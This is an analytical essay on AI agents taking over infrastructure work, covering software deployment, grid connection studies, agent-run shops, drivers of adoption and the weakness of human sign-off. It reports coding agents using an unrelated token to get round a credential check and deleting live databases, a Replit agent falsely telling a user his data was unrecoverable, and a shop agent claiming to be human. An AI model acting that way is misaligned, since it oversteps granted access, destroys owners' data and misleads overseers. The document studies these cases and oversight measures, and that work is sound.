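Suppose the battery is running and its owner wants it to charge later on windy nights. An engineer describes the change to a coding agent. The agent reads the control software, writes new code, runs tests and submits a pull request, a proposed change that others can inspect. Once a person or an automatic rule accepts it, other programs install the new version in "staging", a practice copy of the system. If it works there, they install it in "production", the live system, often on a few machines first. Monitoring software then looks for errors, and engineers can usually restore the old version within minutes.

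An agent is at the second level of delegation if an engineer has to accept each pull request, and at the third if every change that passes the tests goes live.

Agents now start a large share of releases. Guillermo Rauch, who runs the hosting company Vercel, said in June 2026 that agents triggered more than half of its roughly six million daily deployments, up from under 3% six months earlier (paddo, 2026, *The Rollback Is the Product*). The total includes previews, which are trial copies for developers to look at, so agents' share of changes to live services could be quite different. paddo also cites data from the analytics company Faros AI on 22,000 developers, which show a 31.3% rise in the number of changes accepted without any review. Some firms have therefore moved towards the third level, though if few changes skipped review before, most could still be reviewed.

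### What agents have deleted

In April 2026, Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, gave a coding agent a routine task in a staging environment. SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* (2026) reports that when a credential didn't match, the agent looked for a workaround and found an access token in an unrelated file. It used the token to delete the storage volume that held the live database at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, which relies on Crane's account, reports that the deletion took nine seconds and caused a 30-hour outage.

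Abdelwahab's explanation for Railway, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, identifies two weaknesses that had little to do with the agent's intelligence. The token gave access to everything in the customer's account, although Railway also offered tokens with narrower access. And a person who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but there was no such period when a program sent the same command directly. Crane believed the backups were gone too, but Abdelwahab says they only appeared to be and that Railway recovered all the data.

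Railway now applies the 48-hour delay to every deletion and also delays the deletion of backups. Both changes give people time to reverse a mistake, but neither requires a person to approve a deletion first. This works well for databases, but if an agent turns off the battery's cooling and a container catches fire, nobody can undo the damage two days later.

Amazon chose a different remedy after an outage in December 2025. The Financial Times reported that engineers had let the company's coding agent, Kiro, change a system, and that it chose to delete and recreate the environment it was working in. A service that customers use was down for 13 hours, according to The Decoder's summary. Amazon blames user error, specifically a role with the wrong access permissions, and says the same could have happened with any tool or by hand. It also says the fault affected only a cost-tracking service in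 one of its 39 regions, and denies the newspaper's report of a second outage.

These explanations are compatible, since an agent can choose a bad action and an engineer can have given it the permissions to carry it out. Amazon introduced several safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to production. It added this human step even though it sells the agent involved and has as much reason as any company to automate quickly. This is only one case, but it shows that a company can delegate less after a failure.

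In July 2025, an agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database despite a freeze on changes. It told the customer, Jason Lemkin, that he couldn't restore the data, but he restored it himself. Fortune (2025) reports that Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones and building a "planning-only" mode, in which the agent can discuss changes but not make them. In this mode, the agent is a design-only AI and the customer is the implementer. Customers can switch the mode off whenever they want the work done faster.

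### Responding to faults

Firms seem more cautious about letting agents repair live systems than about letting them diagnose faults. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes how the team that runs Kiro's servers handled an alarm at 2:33 on a Sunday morning, when responses from an AI model were stalling. In under 14 minutes, an agent had identified two possible causes, ruled out others, listed the evidence and recommended next steps. The engineer on duty read this and replied with one sentence. This is the second level. The agent only reads data in 96.9% of its actions, and the team can put controls on the rest.

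According to the summary of *Can Claude Fix Itself?* (Palcuie, 2026), models are extremely good at searching logs but weaker at telling causes from coincidences. Alex Palcuie, who works on the reliability of Anthropic's systems, concludes that they can't yet replace human judgement during an incident. An engineer who receives a finished diagnosis in the middle of the night may never consider the real cause if the agent has wrongly ruled it out.

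### What a connection study calculates

Automating grid connection studies, which come before construction, could save the battery's developer far more time than faster software releases, because the wait for a connection is usually the longest wait in the project. ESIG (2025), an association of energy engineers, lists the steps of a study as modeling the network, calculating power flows, finding where equipment would overload, choosing and checking upgrades, and estimating their cost.

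Suppose the battery joins the grid at a substation that already sends 300 megawatts to a city over two lines. Power divides between parallel lines in inverse proportion to their impedance, which is roughly how much each opposes alternating current. The north line has half the impedance of the south line, so it carries two-thirds of the power. Each line can safely carry 450 megawatts.

| Situation | North line | South line |
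|---|---|---|
| Before the battery connects | 200 MW | 100 MW |
| Battery at its full 320 MW | 413 MW | 207 MW |
| Battery at full power, and the north line fails | 0 MW | 620 MW |

Both lines can carry the power as long as neither fails. Because operators plan for such failures, the study would report that the south line could be overloaded by 170 megawatts if the north line failed. The developer might have to pay for a stronger line, or agree to reduce the battery's output whenever the north line fails.

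A real study repeats this for thousands of lines and many possible failures, and usually covers a cluster of proposed plants. If a solar farm in the cluster withdraws, the flows change, and the engineers may have to recalculate what the others owe.

### What operators have measured

MISO, which runs the grid in much of the central United States, has used a program called SUGAR for the first phase of its studies since its 2022 cycle, according to ESIG. SUGAR calculates the flows, identifies upgrades and divides the costs between projects. It is a numerical simulation, not a language model. In slides about MISO's experience, Westphal reports that SUGAR matched more than 99% of the constraints that MISO's existing software found and cut early-phase work from months to days. MISO still validates the upgrades before it publishes the final study, which suggests that SUGAR only makes recommendations.

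The 99% figure measures agreement with the old software, so it can't reveal mistakes that both programs make. If the old software found 500 constraints, SUGAR could also have missed up to four of them. A missed constraint might be trivial, or it might be the south line in the example.

David Rosner, a member of the commission that regulates interstate electricity in the United States, wrote to grid operators about an even larger time saving. One automated platform took 10 days to reproduce a cluster study that had taken people nearly two years, with what Rosner calls largely similar results. This probably overstates the software's advantage, because the original two years may have included waiting for missing data and correcting applications, which a rerun can skip. But even if the software took ten times as long, it would finish in about three months.

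PJM, whose grid serves 67 million people in 13 states and the District of Columbia, has started by using AI to check applications to connect to the grid. Its tool, HyperQ, comes from Tapestry, a project of Google's parent company. HyperQ reads applications of up to 6,000 pages, compares them with the requirements and flags errors. Latitude Media reports that this takes minutes instead of the usual weeks. HyperQ makes recommendations but doesn't decide which plants may connect. PJM accepted more than 700 projects into the first cycle of its reformed process. PJM (2026) said in August that it would evaluate the tool's impact during that cycle, so MISO's results are better evidence for now.

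### Why physical work lags

Faster studies alone don't get projects built. About 46 gigawatts of projects in PJM's region had signed connection agreements by the middle of 2025, but PJM connected only about 2.1 gigawatts that year, according to Energy-Storage.news' *PJM awards interconnection agreements to 23 BESS resources*. At that rate, connecting them all would take about 22 years, though many will probably drop out. PJM says progress after the study depends on permits, supply chains and finance, which it doesn't control.

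Physical work is also harder to speed up with AI. A company can copy a program to a thousand servers in seconds, test the release in staging and reverse it if it fails. A crane can work at only one site at a time, concrete needs time to harden, and an electrician who wires a transformer wrongly may destroy it. Every site has its own slopes, soil and buried pipes, and the drawings may show them incorrectly.

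### Shops run by agents

An agent without a body can get physical work done by paying people to do it. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, has explored this in a series of small businesses.

The first was in Anthropic's San Francisco office, where the two companies let a Claude model run a small automated shop for about a month in 2025, according to Anthropic's *Project Vend*. The model was told to make a profit by stocking popular products from wholesalers, and it could search the web, keep notes, chat with customers and change prices, according to Willison's *Project Vend*. The shop lost money. Anthropic reports that employees persuaded the model to sell them tungsten cubes well below cost, and that it once claimed to be a human in a blue blazer.

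For the second phase, Anthropic used a newer model and added a second agent as chief executive to approve the first one's plans. The Decoder reports that discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but overall results were mixed. Andon Labs continued to handle logistics. In a separate trial, Wall Street Journal reporters manipulated a similar vending machine into giving away its whole stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

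Andon Labs then gave an agent called Luna a real shop, Andon Market in San Francisco, with $100,000 and a three-year lease, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Luna had a company credit card, a phone, email and access to the security cameras. AI Directory reports that it chose the stock, prices and opening hours, found painting and furniture contractors through Yelp, and interviewed applicants by phone before hiring two full-time workers. It also made mistakes with the staff rota and placed large, unnecessary orders.

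In August 2026, the AI store manager Luna recommended dismissing a worker, and people reviewed the decision and carried it out, according to Pandey (2026), in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*. Luna was therefore at the second level for dismissing people, though it had much more freedom in hiring them. It still became known as the first AI store manager to fire a worker. The worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, and Luna had forgotten the lateness policy it had written, according to Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*.

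A similar agent, Mona, opened a café in Stockholm in April 2026, using Google's Gemini model and a budget of $21,000. It arranged electricity and internet contracts, opened accounts with bakeries and other wholesalers, advertised for baristas and obtained permits for food handling and outdoor seating, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026). It also messaged the baristas outside working hours, which is frowned upon in Sweden.

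The application for outdoor seating went through a police website that didn't ask for BankID, Sweden's electronic identity system. According to Andon Labs' account, quoted in Willison (2026), Mona submitted its own sketch of a street it had never seen, and the police returned it for revision, but the application eventually succeeded. Willison objects that such experiments waste the time of people who never agreed to take part. The episode also shows how a small administrative rule can create or remove a human step, since a BankID requirement would have meant that a person had to identify themselves before the sketch reached the police.

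Mona was much worse at running the café than at setting it up. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that by mid-May it had spent more than $16,000 and made $5,700 in sales. Its orders included 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. On some days it failed to order bread in time, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs thinks the agent lost track of earlier orders once they fell outside the text it could process at one time.

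Part of the early spending was on setup, but sales haven't recovered. Customers make fewer than ten purchases on most days, and on many days the fees for running Mona equal or exceed the café's revenue, according to *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026). A café with so few customers couldn't pay a human manager either. Andon Market is also losing money fast, and SFGate's reporter found no customers there in September, according to Slashdot's summary.

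These results wouldn't put competitive pressure on café owners, but Andon Labs describes Andon Market as an experiment that it doesn't expect to make money, and two shops are too few to separate bad management from a bad location. The agents' success with contracts, permits and hiring is more relevant to the battery, because a design-only AI depends on other people for those steps. Forgetting orders, as Mona did, would be a serious obstacle on a four-year project, though a developer could reduce the problem by connecting the agent to an ordinary stock database.

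### Hiring people for single tasks

Luna's painters illustrate how people can do all the physical work without being in charge of it. An agent running the battery project could hire a surveyor for a day, a crane crew for a week and an electrician for each row of containers, and each would follow instructions for one task. Most of the evidence so far that agents hire this way comes from Andon Labs' experiments, but an agent needs little more than a payment card and a website that lists contractors to do it.

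Splitting up the work makes some faults harder to see. Suppose the battery's design has ten sections, and a dangerous mistake can be found only by comparing two of them, such as the section that specifies the gas sensor and the one that lists the gases a failing cell gives off. An engineer who reads the whole design can compare all 45 possible pairs of sections. If two people read five sections each, they can compare 20 pairs between them, or 44%. If five people read two sections each, the total falls to five pairs, or 11%, and if ten people read one section each, it falls to zero.

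Workers on a real site talk to each other, so they would catch more than this. A good electrician may also recognise the wrong sensor from experience. But a worker who refuses to install it has less influence over an agent that can hire a replacement the same afternoon than over a manager who needs them for the next two years.

The law still requires a person or company behind the agent. Fortune (2026) reports that Luna chose its staff, but Andon Labs formally employs them and guarantees their pay. This gives workers someone to complain to or sue. But the legal requirement doesn't ensure that anyone at the company has read the design, and an owner who wanted to delegate everything could meet it by signing the contracts.

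The commissioning engineer is better placed to notice the wrong sensor, because testing the battery means operating its parts together. An agent could divide that job too, by hiring one person to test the sensors and another to test the ventilation. To prevent this, a lender or fire authority could require one named engineer to read the complete design and witness the final tests before the battery starts operating.

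## Whether competition is what drives adoption

The prediction that competition will remove people from this work assumes that organisations automate because their rivals do. *Adopt or Be Undercut* (2026) makes that assumption in its strongest form. It argues that company directors have a duty to run their firms efficiently, which leaves them little choice about adopting AI once similar firms have used it to cut costs. It applies the same reasoning to public bodies.

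The remedy depends on why an organization adopts agents. Critch, for example, wants to reduce competitive pressure to a tolerable level. That could help a battery developer that adopts agents for fear of losing contracts, but it would do nothing for a permit office that adopts them because it is understaffed.

### Four pressures

At least four pressures could lead an organisation to automate, and each should leave different evidence.

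| Pressure | Example from the grid battery | What should happen if this is the main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Rivalry between firms | The developer lets an agent order parts because a competitor gets quotations in a day | Firms adopt AI when they learn that rivals have; firms without rivals adopt it late |
| Staff shortage | Two buyers leave and the developer doesn't replace them | Adoption follows backlogs and empty posts, even where there is no rival |
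| Political demand for faster building | A minister gives the permit office a deadline | Adoption follows new laws and targets, even for projects that couldn't move elsewhere |
| Escalation | Neighbours send 500 AI-written objections, so the town uses AI to sort them | Incoming documents increase first, and the recipients automate afterwards |

The pressures can overlap. A developer may leave jobs unfilled because a rival has lower costs, and competition is then partly the cause of its staff shortage. The best evidence therefore comes from experiments that change one pressure and hold the others constant.

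### What firms do when they learn about rivals

The economist Zoë Cullen and her colleagues ran such an experiment with about 3,000 Italian firms. They asked each firm how many of its competitors used AI and robotics, then told a random half of the firms the true figures. Most firms had guessed too low, by about 25 percentage points on average, according to the UCLA Anderson Review. Of the informed firms, 44.3% planned to adopt robotics by 2027, compared with 37.6% of the others. Because the informed firms were chosen at random, the information probably caused the difference.

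The experiment found no significant effect on plans to adopt AI, though it couldn't rule out a modest one. The clear effect in Italy was on firms' plans to adopt robots, and firms may not carry out those plans.

A firm may copy a competitor that installs robots because it fears losing customers, or because it takes the installation as a sign that robots work in the industry. A study in 12 European Union countries, which the UCLA Anderson Review also describes, gives some evidence about which motive matters more. Firms became more willing to invest in AI when they learned that domestic competitors were doing so, but not when they learned the same about foreign competitors, even those that sold to the same customers on equal terms. Losing a customer does the same harm whichever country the competitor comes from, so fear of losing customers can't be the whole explanation. Firms may regard domestic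 companies as a better guide to whether AI will be profitable under their own laws and wages.

In an undated survey of more than 1,000 managers by the technology site Tech.co, 58% of businesses using AI attributed their decision to pressure from competitors. But Tech.co asked where the pressure to adopt AI was coming from, which assumes there was some.

### More work and no more staff

Purchasing departments expect more work without more people to do it. In late 2025 the consultancy The Hackett Group asked procurement leaders at medium-sized and large companies what they expected in 2026. The Hackett Group's *2026 Procurement Agenda and Key Issues Study Results* (2025) gives these average forecasts:

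| | Expected change in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Workload | +8.0% |
| Procurement staff | −0.9% |
| Operating budget | −0.4% |
| Spending on technology | +6.1% |

If those forecasts are right, each employee will have to handle about 9% more work (1.08 ÷ 0.991 = 1.09). The same study reports an average productivity gain of 9.7% from AI. A department with that gain would just about keep up, with little capacity left over to beat a competitor.

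Christopher Sawchuk, who leads Hackett's procurement practice, said companies would not hire more staff for the extra work, and described a long-term exchange of labour for technology (Zeiger (2026), in *AI, Risk and Productivity Pressures Are Reshaping Procurement Priorities*). A survey of 160 senior procurement leaders by the consultancy ProcureAbility found that 71% considered their teams moderately or highly short of capacity, and 61% faced higher savings targets than the year before (Veloso (2026), in *Procurement leaders face widening gap in resources*). Both consultancies sell help to overstretched departments, so they have an interest in reporting that many departments are overstretched.

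"Shortage" here seems to mean mostly that employers have decided not to hire. Only 20% of Hackett's respondents called recruiting and keeping staff a major concern for their company. Market competition also drew only 20%, ranking 15th of 17 concerns, but it may partly explain why the effect of AI on the business ranked fourth, at 38%. Sawchuk explained that companies worry about adopting AI more slowly than their competitors. Hackett's study therefore supports the workload explanation without ruling out competition.

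Neither pressure has yet removed many people. The Hackett Group (2026) reports that 43% of procurement organisations are pursuing AI, but only 12% use it on a large scale. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that 66% of American firms used AI to assist with tasks and only 2% reported cutting employment because of it.

### Whether agents give firms an advantage

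For rivalry to force firms to automate, the firms that automate first have to gain something by it, or at least appear to. ORO Labs, which sells software for coordinating the steps of a purchase, published a survey of 200 procurement leaders in December 2026 that bears on this. Four in five used AI agents. The survey compared how many leaders in each group reported savings:

| Use of agents | Share reporting savings |
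|---|---|
| No agents | 43% |
| Broad use of agents, without coordination between processes | 46% |
| Agents with coordination between processes | 76% |

If a fifth of the 200 had no agents, the first row covers about 40 people, and its 43% has a margin of error of roughly 15 points either way. The three-point difference between the first two rows is therefore no evidence that agents alone save money.

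The 30-point difference between the second and third rows is probably too large to be chance if each group had at least 40 members. But the survey can't establish that coordination produces savings, because it compares different companies at one moment. ORO would like readers to draw that conclusion, since its product provides this kind of coordination. Suppose that 90% of well-run departments report savings and 30% of badly run ones do, whatever software they use. If 77% of the departments with coordination are well run, and 27% of those without it, then 76% of the first group and 46% of the second will report savings even though the software has no effect. Departments could also have saved money first and then used it to buy the software.

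*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) found signs of this second problem among large American companies. Companies that used more AI had higher market values relative to their assets, but most of that relationship disappeared once the researchers compared each company with itself in other years. This suggests that highly valued companies are more likely to adopt AI. ORO could test whether coordination saves money by introducing its software in randomly chosen divisions of a client and comparing their spending with that of the other divisions.

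The survey can't show a trend either. ORO Labs' 2025 survey, summarised by Digital Commerce 360 (2025), found that 73% of leaders had begun deploying agents. An outside company collected the responses for ORO from more than 200 executives. With samples of that size, a rise from 73% to 80% could easily be chance, even if both surveys asked similar people the same question.

Other surveys also suggest that the gains are small so far. When the research firm Gartner surveyed 213 procurement executives in March and April 2026, they reported less value from AI in purchasing costs and commercial outcomes than in other key areas (Gibson, 2026, *Cost is where AI delivers the least value in procurement*). In an earlier survey of 101 chief procurement officers, Gartner (2026) found that individual employees' productivity gains weren't yet improving their teams' results. *Firm Data on AI* (2026), a survey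 of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, found that 69% of firms used AI, but nine in ten executives had seen no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years.

In the simple market-share model, such results would put g, the faster firm's growth advantage, close to zero for most firms. But the results measure past use, and agents have improved a great deal in 2026. Firms may also act on the advantage they expect a rival to gain. A board that has read about Walmart's savings may order its own purchasing agents before the firm has lost any customers.

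### Why faster work puts pressure on the next person

A firm that automates one step creates a reason to automate the next, even if it has no competitors. The best measurements of this come from software development. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools.

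Developers who had adopted every generation of tool, up to agents that work unsupervised, made 180% more commits (saved changes to the code). They worked on 50% more projects but published only 30% more releases. In the four app marketplaces studied, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total use of new apps didn't rise.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to the people who still have to review changes and manage releases. They estimate how well more code can make up for a lack of human effort, using a measure called the elasticity of substitution. At zero, extra code would be useless without extra review. Their estimate is 0.25, which is quite close to that. A simplified version of their model, with one step of coding and one of review that count equally, is:

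output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × review⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent comes from the elasticity: (0.25 − 1) ÷ 0.25 = −3. All three quantities start at 1.

| Code | Human review | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.21 |
| 2.8 (180% more) | 1 | 1.24 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 1.26 |
| 2.8 | 2 | 2.27 |

Nearly tripling the code raises output by 24%, and even unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. Doubling the capacity for review would have raised output by 21% before the AI arrived, but afterwards it raises output by 83%, from 1.24 to 2.27. The firm can get that capacity by hiring reviewers, giving them better tools or letting AI accept changes without a reviewer. MIT Sloan quotes Demirer advising firms to look for where people spend too much time and see whether AI can help.

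The same could happen to the battery developer. If its design-only AI starts to produce ten good designs a month, the two buyers who turn designs into orders will fall behind, and the developer will want to speed up purchasing even if it has no competitors.

These findings also make rivals look less threatening. A competitor that publishes 30% more releases but attracts no more users hasn't taken anybody's customers. But the study doesn't cover software that companies write for their own use and, according to the study, the figures may not apply outside software, the field where firms have used generative AI most.

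### Objections, comments and bids

AI has made it much cheaper to send officials documents they have to read. In November 2025 the Guardian reported on Objector, a British service that examines a planning application, finds possible grounds for objection and writes the letter for £45. Its founders built it after spending a lot of time fighting an application near their home. A planning lawyer told the newspaper that his firm had seen AI-written objections citing cases that didn't exist. These letters take longer to deal with than accurate ones because somebody has to search for the cases.

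More letters don't necessarily lead a council to automate. English planning officers are supposed to weigh the reasons people give for objecting, not count the objections, so 500 copies of one argument should need little more thought than one. Many councils have also sent applications with more than a certain number of objections to a committee of elected councillors. Under that rule, enough AI-written letters would bring more people into the decision.

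Floods of public comments on proposed US rules predate today's AI. New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments sent to the Federal Communications Commission about its 2017 internet rules were fake, and that simple software had produced many of them. Language models make fake comments harder to recognise because each can be worded differently. In 2025 the air quality agency for the Los Angeles area received more than 20,000 comments opposing proposed limits on gas heaters. The Los Angeles Times later reported that an AI-powered campaign platform had generated them. Agency staff contacted a small sample of the supposed senders, and at least three said they had not written a comment. The agency's board narrowly rejected the limits.

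The clearest evidence that the workload is rising comes from public purchasing, where Wilkinson reported that AI-written replies to market research are already flooding US contracting offices. The evidence that bid protests are adding to the workload is weaker. In 2025 the Government Accountability Office dismissed protests from a company that had repeatedly cited nonexistent decisions, but total protests fell slightly that year.

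Escalation explains automation only if recipients also automate in response, and there is much less evidence of that. Work on PermitAI began in 2023, before AI-written comments were common. The UK government justified Consult, its tool for sorting replies to consultations, by the 75,000 days a year that officials could save on such analysis, which was a staffing problem before anyone used AI to write the replies.

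Recipients can also limit what people send. The US National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, found that one researcher had submitted more than 40 grant applications in a single round. In 2025 it capped applications at six a year for each lead researcher and said it would not accept ones that AI had substantially written. A permit office could similarly charge developers a fee for each revised plan. A cap on objections would be much harder to justify, because residents have a right to be heard, so objections are where escalation is most likely to lead to automation.

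### Competition between countries

Governments openly compete for data centres and the power stations that supply them. The US government called its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*, and on the same day President Trump ordered agencies to speed up federal permits for large data centres and their power supply. Britain has designated "AI Growth Zones", where it promises to help developers with planning permission and grid connections.

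A slow or restrictive country can lose projects. Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 because they used so much electricity and land, and began allowing a limited number again in 2022. During the pause, many developers built in Johor, across the border in Malaysia. But the developers left because of a deliberate policy, so faster paperwork would not have kept them.

Competition between countries can also shorten reviews without any AI. Trump ordered agencies to look for categorical exclusions that could cover data centre projects.

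Projects that can't move abroad help separate the effect of this rivalry from that of domestic politics. England's planning assistant handles home extensions and loft conversions, and the Coast Guard's new system is for bridges, all of which have to be built in a particular place. Governments are automating this work anyway, and the reasons they give are mostly delay, cost and the wish to build more. The new US permitting act sets deadlines for all kinds of projects, and agencies will have to meet them regardless of competition with China.

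Rivalry with other countries is probably one reason politicians want faster permits for data centres and reactors. For most other permits, the demand for speed comes from voters and developers at home, and agencies that didn't get enough staff to meet it have turned to software.

### If rivals agreed to slow down

The evidence that firms adopt agents because of workload and limits on hiring is somewhat stronger than the evidence that they do so because of rivalry. Purchasing leaders describe a gap between work and staff about as large as the productivity gain they report from AI. The Italian experiment found no clear effect of rivals on AI plans, while firms in the 12-country study responded to news about domestic competitors' investment in AI but not to news about foreign competitors' investment. Rivalry may still cause some of the limits on hiring, because a company that competes on price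 has a reason to keep its purchasing department small. One test would be to compare firms that face competition with regulated monopolies, such as local electricity networks. If the monopolies hand over as many purchases to agents, rivalry can't be the main cause.

An agreement between rivals would therefore only partly slow adoption in firms. A developer would feel less need to raise its agent's spending limit from $50,000 to $5 million just because a competitor had, but its buyers would still have 9% more work each and a faster design team waiting for them. An agreement would matter more if agents later began to give firms a large and visible advantage, the situation Critch describes.

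In public bodies, the best-supported explanation for adoption is political demand combined with a shortage of staff to meet it. That demand would outlast an agreement between countries, because voters would still want houses and developers would still want permits. The escalation between neighbours who write objections and officials who read them would also continue. They aren't rivals in a market, and no agreement between developers or governments would stop a resident from paying £45 for an objection letter.

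Money for more staff could relieve pressures that an agreement wouldn't. If the fire officer who reviews the grid battery has a six-month backlog, a second officer would shorten the wait and leave a person able to refuse the plan. But the town would have to pay that officer every year, and a software licence will probably cost less.

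## Whether a human sign-off is still a check

A town that buys software instead of hiring a second fire officer will probably keep the first officer's signature on every approval. Removing the signature would require changing the fire code and probably the insurer's terms. But the time the officer spends on each plan can fall from three days to ten minutes without any rule change. The third prediction about this work is that most human steps will change in the same way, with software making the decisions and the same people still signing the contracts and permits.

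It would suit almost everyone involved if the officer approved plans on the software's advice without reading them carefully. The developer would get its permit sooner, and the town could still tell residents that an official approved the plan. If the software is right 95% of the time, a careful reading finds no mistake in its advice on 19 plans out of 20, and it adds to a backlog that the mayor can see. The officer can also share the blame for accepting bad advice, but would bear it alone for wrongly overruling the software.

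Competitive pressure could shorten the review while legal duties preserve the signature. PermitAI, SimplifAI and China's bid-checking software all leave the decision to an official, which is equally consistent with this prediction and with the prediction that institutions will keep people.

### Green's argument against oversight rules

Requiring a person to approve an algorithm's output may even do harm. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 policies, 23 of them laws or bills. Some forbid fully automated decisions, but an agency can comply by having somebody click "approve". Others let officials override the algorithm, but Green cites evidence that people usually do so in the wrong cases. American judges, for example, often override a program's recommendation to release a defendant, and do so more harshly when the defendant is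 Black. A third group of policies requires "meaningful" oversight without defining it.

Green's second objection is that these rules make it easier to adopt algorithms that nobody would trust to decide alone. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, because the judge would still decide the sentence. It upheld the sentence in that case on the grounds that the judge would have imposed it anyway. Green points out that the score is useful only if it can change sentences, in which case it needs to be accurate.

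The rules also shift blame to the person who signs off. When Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the system and the police chief all blamed the investigators. The chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. A town could similarly justify buying a poor plan-checking program by saying that a fire officer signs every plan, and then blame the officer for a fire.

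Green would require an agency to justify an algorithm in writing, show evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and win public approval before using the algorithm. He accepts that a trustworthy algorithm can make decisions mostly or entirely on its own when they need little discretion. By that standard, SolarAPP+, which issues routine solar permits without an official, may be easier to defend than a tool whose recommendations an official signs without reading.

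Much of Green's evidence concerns risk scores and face matches, which give a reviewer little to check. Newer tools give reasons and sources. England's planning assistant, now called PlanAssist, for example, quotes the policy behind each conclusion.

### How professionals respond to wrong advice

Citations can make reviewers less careful. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports on 46 physicians who answered questions about medical cases with and without a language model's help. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with the model, and helpful changes of mind outnumbered harmful ones by nearly five to one. When the physicians had been wrong and the model was right, they adopted its answer 77% of the time if they thought a cited source supported it, and 34% of the time otherwise. But when they had been right and the model was wrong, the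 share who kept their own answer fell from 92% to 35% if a citation seemed to support the model's answer.

A hospital would welcome the higher average, but a supporter of design-only AI would worry about the fall from 92% to 35%, because their safety argument depends on what people do when the AI is wrong.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's influence on clinical reasoning, describes the experiment with the largest effects, by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

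| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures don't transfer directly to a real clinic, where users would soon stop trusting an AI that was wrong 30% of the time. Experience helped, but the most experienced group still got more than half of the misleading cases wrong.

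Time and effort also matter. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, found signs that time pressure draws their judgements closer to the AI's advice. In an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), 2,784 people checked an AI's labels and corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra work. Many offices create this condition by accident, since an official can usually accept a recommendation with one click but has to write a paragraph to reject it.

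Other experiments found much less deference. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), the general public followed wrong advice on easy identification tasks an estimated 18.2% of the time, and West Point cadets 8.3%. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found weak or no evidence of automation bias in studies where experts did a task from their own job. Much of the strongest evidence of this bias came from online workers with no stake in the answer. An experiment with 1,345 civil servants also found no automation bias, but it took place shortly after a scandal over a discriminatory algorithm in childcare benefits, which may have made them unusually careful about trusting software.

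Reviewers can also fail without deferring to the AI. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for their paper *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Each professional made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or loan. One group had no AI, a second had advice from an AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had advice from an AI that used both and favoured men. The researchers told the third group that relying on the advice might lead them to discriminate.

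In a conference summary, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report that the professionals followed the AI's advice in 55% of cases, whether or not the AI was biased. Random choices would have matched the advice about half the time, so the professionals showed little deference to the AI. Their approval still wasn't a check, because they were no more likely to reject advice from a biased AI than from an unbiased one. In later interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and asked for better guidance on when to overrule an AI.

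### What approval records show

The most data on sign-offs comes from software. A coding agent can ask its user for permission before it runs a command, and the company that makes the agent can count the answers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. That figure alone is weak evidence of whether users are checking the commands, since most of them are safe.

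Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands overall, about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check called auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

The overlap between what people and the software caught is more troubling for anyone who hopes to combine human and automated review. People caught six of the 116 commands that the software missed, or 5%, compared with about 15% of the commands it blocked. Adding a person to the software would have raised the total caught only from 937 to 943.

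Anthropic used these results to justify making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers were also working on code that wasn't theirs, and an engineer protecting a live battery would probably pay more attention. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for a whole task. Some of those rejections must be matters of taste, but people evidently read a plan before they answer. The battery's developer might therefore get a better check by asking an engineer to approve the complete equipment list once than by asking for approval of 400 orders separately.

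The wording of an approval request can make proper review impossible. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the request showed a command but not its effect on the files. A buyer who sees "approve order 4471" likewise can't tell from the request what approving it will do.

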